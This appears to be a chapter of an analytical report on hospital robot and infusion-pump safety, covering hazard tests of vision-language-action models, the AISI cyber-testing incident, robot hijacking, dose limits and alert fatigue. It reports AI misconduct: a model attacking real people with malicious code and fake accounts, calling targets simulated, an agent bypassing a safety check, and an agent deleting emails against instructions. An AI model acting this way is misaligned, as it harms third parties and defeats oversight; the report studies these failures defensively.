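In that test, the model chose from a list of skills, and other software was supposed to carry them out. Some newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can recognize when a movement they can make would be dangerous.

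Researchers built pairs of household tasks that need almost the same movement, one safe and one hazardous, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a cooker. They then trained four models on only the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the hazardous tasks, which they had never practised, because the training had taught them how to move but not when to refrain. The same thing happened with a real robot arm.

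Clumsiness can also make a test misleading. If a robot doesn't give a patient the wrong drug only because it can't pick up the vial, testers might record this as safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by recording how far each robot got, so that they didn't count a robot as cautious if it began a hazardous action and then dropped the object. A hospital testing its own robots should do the same.

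They also tried two remedies. The first was a separate AI model that monitored the robot and stopped it before it committed to a dangerous action, but the robot could still carry out any dangerous action the monitor missed. The second was training the robots on examples of refusal, but the robots relied on superficial cues when safe and hazardous tasks looked or sounded alike. Medicines are likely to be difficult for both remedies, since vials of different drugs can look much the same.

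### Harm that nobody ordered

Testing whether a model obeys harmful orders gives weak evidence about misalignment, in which a model acts harmfully without being told to. The best recent evidence about misalignment comes from software, not robots.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Mythos 5, did this in nine of 43 runs. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. If the two counts cover the same exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action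 in about one run in five, and the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody had told the model to attack the maintainer. AISI found that this did no real-world harm.

The result shows that a capable model can pursue a legitimate task by means its operators never authorised. The one-in-five figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

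*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. This could have been an honest mistake, so AISI's researchers repeated the exercise in simulated versions to check. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

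Questioning a model is therefore a poor way for a hospital to predict what the model will do. A robot's AI might correctly answer that an action would kill the patient and still take that action in the middle of a task. The excuse about simulation is also a particular worry for robots, because developers train and test them in simulated rooms, and a model could mistake a real ward for another test. AISI's work did not involve robots, so this is only a possibility so far.

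More encouragingly, AISI found in separate tests that two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never tried to sabotage safety research of their own accord. But AISI tested a limited number of situations and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. A hospital would have the same doubts about a care robot that behaved well in a trial.

AISI's response to the incident is a useful example for hospitals. AISI studied what had gone wrong with the AI, but it also added environment-side safeguards without waiting for a better model. It tightened security and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

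### When an attacker takes control

An attacker can hijack a robot by manipulating its AI model, as with the planted instructions that CAISI warns about, or by bypassing the model, for example by breaking into the robot's motors or controllers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of research up to August 2026, that manipulating the model can be enough to control the robot. Developers have built filters that try to catch such attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in simulated homes in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, and no single filter was best for safety, usefulness and speed.

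The TUG delivery cart is an example of the second route. In April 2022 the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of five flaws in the server that controls these robots. Its advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, gave the worst a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker could have taken control of the robots without logging in. HC3, part of the US health department, passed the warning on to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* (2022).

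Ducklin reports in *Hospital robot system gets five critical security holes patched* that an attacker could have opened the cart's drawers, cancelled its tasks, tracked its position, changed its speed and taken photographs with it. Ducklin adds that a TUG can apparently carry up to 600 kilograms at just under 3 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the load alone would have about 200 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice as much as the 150-kilogram robot moving at a slow walk in the earlier example. Control over the cart's speed and route could therefore have been dangerous even if the drawers held nothing harmful.

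The warning followed a report from researchers at the security company Cynerio, not an attack. Aethon, the manufacturer, fixed the flaws before the details became public, and CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting them. The server at the hospital where the researchers were working could not be reached from the internet, so an attacker would first have needed a way into the hospital's network. But criminals do get into hospital networks, and Ducklin points out that a firewall gives little protection against someone already inside.

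None of the five flaws involved AI, so a model trained to refuse harmful orders would have made no difference. The drawer locks would not have helped either. They could stop a passer-by from taking medicine from the cart, but they would have opened for anyone who could send the right command to the server.

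## How do hard and soft limits on infusion pumps work, and which stop errors?

A dose limit on an infusion pump acts at the last moment, after drawer locks and an AI model's refusals, when someone has connected the drug and is trying to start it. Smart pumps log each warning and what the user did next, so there is far more data on dose limits than on most hospital safeguards. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found smart pumps in 89.5 percent of American hospitals in 2018.

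The logs show that users dismiss most soft-limit warnings and carry on. A hard limit stops every entry above it, as long as the user has selected the right drug and not bypassed the limits. It is much less clear that either kind of limit has reduced injuries or deaths, because researchers have mostly counted warnings and errors instead.

### From choosing a drug to starting the pump

A smart pump compares each entry with its *drug library*, the hospital's stored list of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. The nurse usually works through these steps, most of which come from ECRI's description:

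1. Choose the care area, such as adult critical care.
2. Choose the drug and its concentration.
3. Enter the patient's weight, if the dose depends on it.
4. Enter either the dose rate or the flow rate. The pump calculates the other.
5. Enter either the total volume or the duration. Again, the pump calculates the other.

The pump then compares the dose with the limits for that drug in that care area. If the dose is within them, the infusion starts. If the dose is above the soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, and if it is above the hard limit, the pump does not start the infusion. The pumps that Souza and colleagues studied also gave a dismissible warning when someone changed the flow rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

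UConn's *BD Alaris Guardrails Editor Data Set Report* (2022) lists the drug library for one American hospital's pumps in 149 pages. For each drug, it has columns for a soft minimum, a soft maximum and a hard maximum. Hospitals do not set every limit for every drug. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied a library for newborns in which only 60 percent of the entries had a hard maximum. For the other 40 percent, the pump would not block any dose for being too high.

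The same drug can also have different limits in different care areas. NVKF's *Leidraad Infusietechnologie* (2026), a Dutch guideline on infusion equipment, recommends a separate drug library for each type of ward, because intensive care needs more drugs than a general ward and may use them differently. A nurse who picks the wrong care area therefore gets the wrong limits.

The pump physically controls only the flow of fluid. It works out the flow from the other entries:

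flow rate (mL/h) = dose rate (units/kg/h) × weight (kg) ÷ concentration (units/mL)

For a drug whose dose does not depend on weight, the calculation leaves out weight. The dose on the screen is the result of this calculation, so it is correct only if the drug, concentration and weight are correct. If a nurse enters a 7-kilogram baby's weight as 70 kilograms, the baby gets ten times too much, while the screen shows a normal dose per kilogram. NVKF recommends setting limits on weight and concentration as well as dose where the pump allows it. A weight limit would catch this mistake.

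### Five mistakes with an invented drug

Suppose a drug comes in bags containing 2 units per millilitre. The usual dose is 5 units an hour, and the hospital has set a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 20. The doctor has ordered the usual dose. The table shows what happens if the nurse makes one of five mistakes.

| Mistake | What the pump does | Dose the patient gets (units/h) | Does a limit catch it? |
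|---|---|---|---|
| Enters 50 | Will not start | None until the nurse changes the entry | Yes |
| Enters 15 | Warns, then runs if the nurse confirms | 15 if the nurse confirms | Only if the nurse acts on the warning |
| Enters 9 | Runs | 9 | No |
| Selects the wrong drug | Applies the other drug's limits | Could be well above 20 | Only by luck |
| Programs the equivalent of 50 in basic mode | Runs | 50 | No |

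*Basic mode* means running a smart pump without its drug library. The user enters everything by hand, and the pump applies no dose limits.

The hard limit can fail to stop an overdose if the nurse selects the wrong drug. Suppose the nurse connects a bag of the invented drug but selects a different one on the screen. The other drug comes at the same concentration, with a usual dose of 40 units an hour and a hard limit of 100. The nurse enters 40. The pump runs at 20 millilitres an hour, which gives the patient 40 units an hour of the invented drug, twice its hard limit. The pump gives no warning because 40 is a normal dose of the drug on the screen.

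A mistake in preparing the bag has a similar effect. If the bag contains 20 units per millilitre instead of 2, a correct entry of 5 units an hour delivers 50. The pump would reject an entry of 50, but it delivers that dose from the wrongly filled bag without warning. A hard limit at the bedside gives almost no protection if a compounding robot, like the one in Beijing, puts the wrong amount of drug in the bag.

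ECRI also warns about typing a number in the wrong field. If the nurse types 5 as the flow rate instead of the dose rate, the patient gets 5 millilitres, or 10 units, an hour. That is double the order but does not exceed the soft limit.

Whether a limit catches an error also depends on the dose the doctor ordered. If someone enters *k* times the ordered dose *d*, the entry exceeds the hard limit *H* only if *k* is greater than *H/d*. For an order of 5 units, any entry more than four times the order exceeds the hard limit of 20. For an order of 1.5 units, the entry has to be more than about 13 times the order, so a misplaced decimal point, which gives 15 units, triggers only a soft warning. Patients on the smallest doses get the least protection, unless the hospital puts them in a care area with lower limits.

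Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested this on real pumps at a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki. They set soft limits 10 percent above the highest usual doses of several drugs, then programmed the pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. Warnings went off for all 32 tenfold errors and 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors (59 percent), but for none of the 32 correct doses. The errors that set off no warning were multiples of low doses.

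The pumps did much worse at catching mix-ups, warning in only 24 of 98 cases when the researchers gave one drug at the rate meant for another. The researchers were also generous in counting every warning as a success, whether or not a busy nurse would have acted on it. They had used only soft limits because some babies in intensive care need more than the usual maximum.

### What happens when the pump refuses

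*The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010) used a simulated ward to compare a traditional pump, a smart pump, and a smart pump with a barcode scanner. When the dose was above a hard limit, nurses corrected the error 75 percent of the time with the smart pump and 38 percent of the time with the traditional one. When the dose was above only a soft limit, the smart pump made no significant difference.

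That result suggests that the refusal helped and that a warning alone did not. A quarter of the errors remained, even though a hard limit blocks every dose above it. After a refusal, the nurse may still not know the correct dose, and a nurse who thinks the limit is wrong can often start again in basic mode. Hospital logs usually record that the pump blocked a dose, but not whether the error was then corrected.

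The barcode scanner barely changed the figure for hard limits, which rose to 79 percent, but it helped much more when the infusion was for the wrong patient. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses in Trbovich and colleagues' experiment remedied 88 percent of wrong-patient errors with the scanner, 58 percent with the smart pump alone and 46 percent with the traditional pump. The scanner can compare the patient's wristband with the order, whereas a dose limit does not identify the patient.

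The best evidence on adding hard limits in real hospitals comes from a study of vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) examined five hospitals in one network that added hard limits to their existing soft ones. It compared 19,377 pump entries from before the change with 46,303 from after. The share of alerts that were effective, which the study counted as errors prevented, rose from 23.0 to 37.3 percent.

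Some of that rise probably comes from the counting method. Users can't dismiss a hard limit, so adding hard limits would raise the share of effective alerts even if nurses paid no more attention than before. Alerts also fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent of entries. Together, these figures mean that effective alerts rose from about 11 to about 15 per 1,000 entries, a smaller increase than the rise in their share of all alerts suggests.

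The change in the size of the errors is more persuasive. Doses above the soft limit exceeded it by an average of 188 percent before the hospitals added hard limits, and by 95 percent afterwards. For the invented drug, with its soft limit of 10, that would be a fall from about 29 units an hour to about 20. Hard limits are meant to remove the largest overdoses and leave the smaller ones, which is the pattern Vadiei and colleagues found. But the comparison had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

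### How often users dismiss a soft limit

The *override rate* is the share of dismissible warnings after which the user goes ahead without changing anything. Melton and colleagues examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati between 2014 and 2016. Nurses overrode 79 percent of the 10,168 warnings about doses above a soft maximum and about 65 percent of the warnings about doses below a soft minimum.

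Souza and colleagues found an even higher override rate in a much larger set of records, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. On average, users overrode 92.9 percent of soft-limit warnings and 97.8 percent of warnings about sudden changes in rate. Together these two kinds of warning appeared more than 3.8 million times, and users changed the infusion after only about 3.6 percent of them.

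Overriding a warning is often correct, because some patients need an unusually high dose. These override rates also count every warning, even when many come from the same patient. In one month of Melton and colleagues' data, a single patient accounted for three quarters of all warnings. A nurse with good reason to dismiss that patient's warnings would have had to do so repeatedly, raising the override rate each time.

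Soft limits can still stop some errors. In Cincinnati, nurses cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions after a soft-maximum warning, compared with 160 attempts that exceeded a hard maximum. Melton and colleagues argue that these changes probably corrected real errors, because the nurses could easily have carried on. A 2020 review by Kuitunen and colleagues was less encouraging, finding that between 4.8 and 14 percent of soft alerts led to an averted error in studies without a comparison group.

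A warning that works one time in ten may be worth having when a nurse makes a slip, but it is a very weak barrier because whoever is programming the pump can always dismiss it. None of these studies included a robot, so they don't show how one might respond to such a warning.

### What a blocked entry is worth

All 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum in Cincinnati ended in a cancelled entry, because the pump did not allow an override. Some of the doses were between 7 and 29 times the maximum. The errors included misplaced decimal points, confusion between two drugs running at the same time, and using the continuous infusion setting to give a single quick dose.

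Melton and colleagues then examined 20 of the blocked entries. Fifteen were real discrepancies. The other five appeared to be attempts at priming, filling the empty tubing with the drug before treatment starts. Nurses had programmed a high rate to finish this in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. If the same proportion held for all 160 blocked entries, about 40 would have been priming and 120 would have been errors. Because the sample was small, the true share of priming could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly a half.

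Souza and colleagues counted 425,898 "good catches", their term for alerts that lead to reprogramming, and attributed 68 percent of them to hard limits. That share comes largely from how they defined a good catch, so it isn't strong evidence that hard limits stop most errors. They counted every hard-limit event, whatever the user did next, but counted soft-limit warnings only when the user changed the infusion. They also state that a user who meets a hard limit must either reprogram the infusion or stop using the library. A nurse who met a hard limit and then gave the same dose in basic mode, without the library, could therefore appear in the data as a good catch.

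Souza and colleagues published their results in September 2026, but the data end in September 2020, and hospitals may have changed their libraries since then. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Baxter has an interest in a high count of good catches but not in a high override rate, so the override rate is more trustworthy. Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the original entries would have harmed anyone.

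Comparing hospitals shows that the raw count means little. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions in five units at a hospital in Bogotá during 2023, the hospital's first year of monitoring its pumps this way. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| | Melton and colleagues | Souza and colleagues | Narváez-Martínez and colleagues |
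|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One newborn intensive care unit | 90 institutions | Five adult intensive care units |
| Years of data | 2014–2016 | 2014–2020 | 2023 |
| Share of infusions in basic mode | 13% | 4% | 34% |
| Hard-limit events | 160 | 289,650 | 5,589 |
| Infusions using the library, per hard-limit event | About 2,000 | 46 | 4 |

Nurses in Bogotá met a hard limit almost 500 times as often as nurses in Cincinnati, but it is implausible that they made 500 times as many dangerous mistakes. Most of the gap probably comes from where each hospital set its limits and how many times staff retried a blocked entry. The studies also counted slightly different things, since Melton and colleagues included only continuous infusions and the upper limit. Only 1,814 of the blocks in Bogotá involved the high-alert drugs that Narváez-Martínez and colleagues analysed in detail.

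Even so, some of the blocked entries in Bogotá were enormous. The largest for noradrenaline, a vasopressor, was 350 times the hard limit. An entry that large is hard to explain as a deliberate treatment decision, and hard limits work best against entries like this.

Fewer blocked entries can also mean that patients are safer. *Beneficios y riesgos en el uso de bombas de infusión inteligentes* ("Benefits and risks of using smart infusion pumps"), by Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez (2026), describes a study by Van Horn and colleagues of pumps treating children. The hospitals connected the pumps to the electronic orders so that staff no longer had to type in each dose. Events that the researchers classed as averted harm fell from 1,731 to 295, although the number of infusions went up. The estimated savings from averted harm fell from $5.7 million to $0.6 million. Both figures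 probably fell because staff were making fewer errors for the limits to block.

The number of blocked entries therefore doesn't show how many deaths the limits prevented. Some entries were deliberate, some would have done no harm, and a nurse or doctor would have noticed others in time. A hospital can learn more by reviewing a sample of blocked entries one at a time, as Melton and colleagues did, than by counting them all.

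### How much runs without any limits

A hard limit applies only while the pump is using its library. NVKF explains that hospitals can't block basic mode in a pump's standard configuration, because staff must be able to give a drug by hand in an emergency. It adds that if staff regularly leave the library to get round a hard limit, the hospital should revise the library.

The share of infusions that run outside the library varies widely. It was 4 percent across the institutions that Souza and colleagues studied, and 27 percent in the worst single set of records. *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (Hughes, Cole and Tims, 2024) describes a children's hospital where only 46 percent of infusions used the library at first. Updating the library did more than any other measure to raise that figure.

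Many of these infusions bypass the library because it is incomplete, not because the nurse wants to avoid a limit. In Cincinnati, nurses often used basic mode because the library did not list the fluid. Richtlijnendatabase's *Characteristics of included studies* (2026), which accompanies the Dutch guideline, summarises a study of 16 hospitals by Lyons and colleagues (2018). Of 640 infusions on smart pumps, 356 used the library. In 215 cases the drug was not in the library, and in 67 it was there but the nurse did not use it. So most of the infusions that did not use the library were due to missing entries, which a hospital can fix.

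The remaining 67 infusions matter more for safety, because they made up about 10 percent of the total and the pump did not apply limits it had available. The figures do not show how many of these infusions involved dangerous drugs or doses, but they show that hard limits apply only inside the library. A robot that could select basic mode would have no dose limit, so a hospital that wants hard limits to restrain a robot has to prevent it from selecting that mode.

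### Whether patients come to less harm

Switching the limits on and off and comparing what happens to patients is a better test than counting alerts. Rothschild and colleagues did this with several hundred heart-surgery patients in *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2005). The patients had the same pumps throughout, but the drug library that contains the limits was active only in some periods. Serious medication errors were more frequent with the library on (2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days) than with it off (2.03), but the difference was small enough to be chance.

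Rothschild and colleagues thought poor compliance was a large part of the explanation. Nurses bypassed the library for about a quarter of infusions and often overrode the warnings when they did use it. This is plausible, but it may not explain everything. According to Sánchez Piedra and colleagues, the studies that found no significant fall in preventable harm include a randomised trial, and the lack of benefit persisted after adjusting for how well staff used the pumps.

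The trial is also weak evidence about hard limits. Kuitunen and colleagues' 2020 review groups it with studies of pumps that had only soft limits, so the trial mainly shows that warnings staff could dismiss did not help. Even with hard limits, a trial of that size would have been unlikely to detect a benefit, because very large overdoses are rare. In Cincinnati, the pumps blocked only about one infusion in 2,000. According to the same review, pumps with both kinds of limit were unlikely to reduce errors overall, but the errors counted in this research include many small deviations that no sensible hard limit would block.

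Later studies are more favourable to smart pumps but not much more reliable. NVKF pooled four of them and found 122 medication errors per 1,000 with traditional pumps and 77 per 1,000 with smart pumps, a relative risk of 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.87). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but none of the studies was randomised, their results varied widely, and they did not adjust for other differences between the groups. NVKF rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. It found no evidence on whether smart pumps reduce complications, and it recommends them only conditionally, partly because of its members' experience.

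Smart pumps can also cause new problems. Sánchez Piedra and colleagues describe a study by Guerin and colleagues (2015) at a hospital for mothers and children. Staff reported 1,432 incidents involving intravenous drugs in the year before the hospital introduced smart pumps, 1,834 in the first year afterwards and 1,389 in the second. Incidents involving the equipment itself rose from 8 to 92 before falling to 55. Staff may have reported more because they were paying closer attention to the new pumps, but the figures don't show a large fall in risk.

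These results are modest partly because a dose limit can catch few medication errors. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites an earlier hospital-wide survey of infusions, which found 37 with the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The researchers estimated that a smart pump working on its own would have prevented only one of those errors. In Helsinki, Kuitunen and colleagues found that only 21 of 601 medication error reports from the newborn unit involved a wrong infusion rate. Both figures describe ordinary mistakes by staff, not the doses a misaligned or hijacked robot would choose.

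There is good evidence that hard limits block very large doses, but poor evidence that they save lives. Blocking matters most for restricting a robot. A hospital can test whether a working pump rejects an entry of 50 when the hard limit is 20, so it doesn't need a clinical trial to establish this. It does need to know what could still reach the patient while the pump is working as designed.

### What a hard limit cannot detect

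A hard limit can cap the dose reliably only if the bag contains the drug and strength selected on the pump. Otherwise, the dose shown on the screen is not what the patient is getting. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues add that a smart pump working on its own can't detect that it is connected to the wrong patient, that the dose differs from the doctor's order, or that the patient's condition has changed. NVKF warns of duplicate doses where pumps have no link to the patient's record. Each pump could then be within its limit while the patient received too much in total.

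Connecting the pump to the electronic order closes some of these gaps. With the invented drug, the pump would receive the order for 5 units directly, so the nurse could not type 9 by mistake. Sánchez Piedra and colleagues describe a study by Skog and colleagues in which errors fell from 114.6 to 96.5 per 100 infusions after hospitals made this connection. Many of the remaining errors happened when staff programmed the pump by hand instead of using the link. The connection also makes it possible to change the pump's dose indirectly, through the patient's record. If a robot or an attacker changed the order from 5 to 9, the nurse would see a dose that matched the record.

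Dose limits also do little to prevent an infusion from being interrupted. A pump can have a hard minimum, and the pumps in Cincinnati blocked 34 entries below one. But a minimum applies to the dose someone enters and can't keep an infusion running after someone switches the pump off or disconnects the line. For a patient whose blood pressure depends on a vasopressor, an interruption could be as dangerous as an overdose.

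The hardest errors to stop are harmful doses below the hard limit. A hospital has to set each hard limit high enough for the patients who need the most, or the pump will block their treatment. A smaller or frailer patient in the same care area may be in danger at a dose well under that limit. Separate libraries and weight-based limits reduce this problem but can't remove it, because two patients of the same weight on the same ward can tolerate very different amounts. A hard limit of 20 units would stop a robot from giving anyone 50 units of the invented drug, but not from giving 19 to a patient who could survive only 12.

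## Why are warnings overridden, and what changes when a robot gets them?

People dismiss most warnings because most need no action. In the largest set of pump records, users overrode about 93 percent of soft-limit warnings. A robot would not get tired of warnings, but if its AI had a harmful goal, it could dismiss every one. A hospital could make a person approve the robot's requests instead, but that person would get tired of them. In the largest recent test with an AI agent that writes software, people approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw.

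### How people learn to dismiss warnings

People who receive many warnings that need no action tend to pay less attention to later ones, which is called *alert fatigue*. A soft limit has to be fairly close to the usual dose to catch everyday slips, so it also triggers warnings for unusual doses that a doctor intended. Dangerous slips are rare, so most warnings concern doses that will do no harm. A nurse who has dismissed 30 warnings without any bad result may dismiss the 31st without reading it.

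*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, staff have too much work, or too many useless warnings among the useful ones, to think about each warning. In desensitisation, they respond less and less to a warning they have already seen many times. A lighter workload would relieve overload, but staff could still easily ignore a warning that keeps repeating.

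In the data from Melton and colleagues, one patient in the Cincinnati newborn unit accounted for three quarters of a month's warnings. That patient's infusions set off 412 of the month's 523 warnings about midazolam, a sedative, and all 415 about hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, which is about 27 warnings a day. Repeated warnings in the unit most often involved babies near the end of life, whose doctors had raised their sedatives and painkillers far above the usual dose. Nurses had good reason to dismiss these warnings. But if someone had then mistyped one of those doses, the pump might have shown a warning that looked just like the earlier ones.

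Warnings appeared on only about 4 percent of the unit's infusion starts, but some infusions set off many. Of the infusions with any warning, half had just one and 17 percent had between 4 and 34. Nurses in newborn intensive care also hear 12 to 16 alarms an hour from patient monitors, according to research that Melton and colleagues cite, so even a rare pump warning competes with many other alarms for their attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from monitors, and in some hospitals staff deliberately disabled alarms. Timing matters too. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

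It is harder to show that fatigue makes people override more warnings. In Cincinnati, the override rate for dismissible and non-dismissible warnings combined rose from 71.4 percent in 2014 to 76.4 percent in 2016, although the pump's limits did not change significantly. Melton and colleagues suspect desensitisation but consider the rise too small to be sure. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients, and the study relied partly on nurses' own accounts.

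### Why a high override rate doesn't show that staff were wrong

Suppose 7 of every 100 warnings concern a real mistake, and a nurse heeds exactly those 7. The nurse overrides 93 percent of the warnings, and every decision is correct. Another nurse who heeded 7 warnings at random would have the same override rate but miss nearly all the mistakes. Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their pump records can't show which overrides were appropriate.

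To find out whether prescribers respond correctly to warnings, a hospital would need reviewers to take a sample of overridden and heeded warnings, judge from each patient's record whether the dose was right, and then check what happened to the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies that did part of this for warnings in prescribing software. Across the studies, prescribers overrode 46 to 96 percent of warnings, and reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. Only five studies looked at harm. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, so the reviewers did identify the riskier decisions.

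Two studies show how little we can learn from the override rate. Wong and colleagues studied dose warnings in intensive care, and Poly and colleagues included that study in their review. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

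| | Intensive care dose warnings | Outpatient kidney warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 93% | 78% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 89% | 29% |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings | 10 | 55 |
| Warnings heeded per 100 | 7 | 22 |
| Largest possible share of justified warnings that staff heeded | 40% | 28% |

The last row assumes that every warning staff heeded was justified. The intensive care staff overrode a larger share of warnings, but their overrides were much more often appropriate. Even so, they heeded at most four in ten of the justified warnings. A hospital that knew only that 89 percent of its overrides were appropriate might wrongly conclude that its warnings were working well.

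### One harmful request in a thousand

The same problem would affect a system that screened a robot's requests. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 requests for drugs and one of them is harmful. A warning system flags 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. On average it flags 0.95 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones (999 × 0.05), so the chance that a flagged request is harmful is:

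0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 0.019

About one in 54 warnings is correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that only to one in 51, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it to about one in 6.

Suppose a person reviews the flagged requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 93 percent of its permission requests. If the hospital's approver also rejects 7 percent of flagged requests, and can't tell the harmful ones from the rest, the chance of stopping the harmful request is 0.95 × 0.07, or about 7 percent. The approver also rejects three or four harmless requests, which delays those patients' drugs.

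A real approver should do better than chance, since some dangerous requests look dangerous.

### If the robot receives the warning

A robot with a well-behaved AI might handle a pump's warnings better than a nurse does, because it could read the hundredth warning as carefully as the first and check the dose against the doctor's order every time.

This care is no protection if the robot is misaligned or hijacked. A soft limit only requires confirmation, and the AI that chose the harmful dose could give it every time. The pump would log each confirmation as an ordinary override, and in a hospital where people override nine warnings in ten, nobody would have much reason to notice.

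AI agents sometimes treat a check as an obstacle even when they have no harmful goal. Anthropic describes a case where a command failed a safety check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic classes behaviour like this as overeagerness, because the agent was trying to finish the user's task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop. An instruction to ask first is a model-side safeguard, so it works only if the model follows it.

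A hospital could instead prevent the robot from confirming doses above a soft limit, which would make the limit hard for the robot but leave it soft for nurses. If the robot entered a dose above the limit, the pump would block it and alert a nurse, who could still decide to give it. The pump would need a reliable way to tell whether the nurse or the robot was programming it, and the nurse would need to think before deciding.

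### If a person must approve the robot's requests

The best evidence on how people handle such requests comes from software, where AI agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate in Claude Code had reached 97 percent by August 2026. Like a pump's override rate, this figure doesn't show that users were wrong, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

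Anthropic ran an experiment in which the right answer was known, hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

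The testers were working on practice projects, so they had less to lose than a nurse would. Anthropic also has an interest in a low human score, because it sells an automated reviewer as the alternative to human approval. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

Fatigue isn't the only reason people approve too much. Yan asked people who don't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. When the assistant asked about every action, participants approved those seven 40 percent of the time. The requests were in plain language, and the sessions took about 11 minutes, which left participants little time to tire. Some of the extra actions seemed helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent approved. Others were more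 serious, and about a third of participants let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old work file. A care robot's request could seem just as plausible.

Approval also tends to rise with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

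*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that clinical staff would take more care because lives are at stake. Of the 203 software developers surveyed, 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage.

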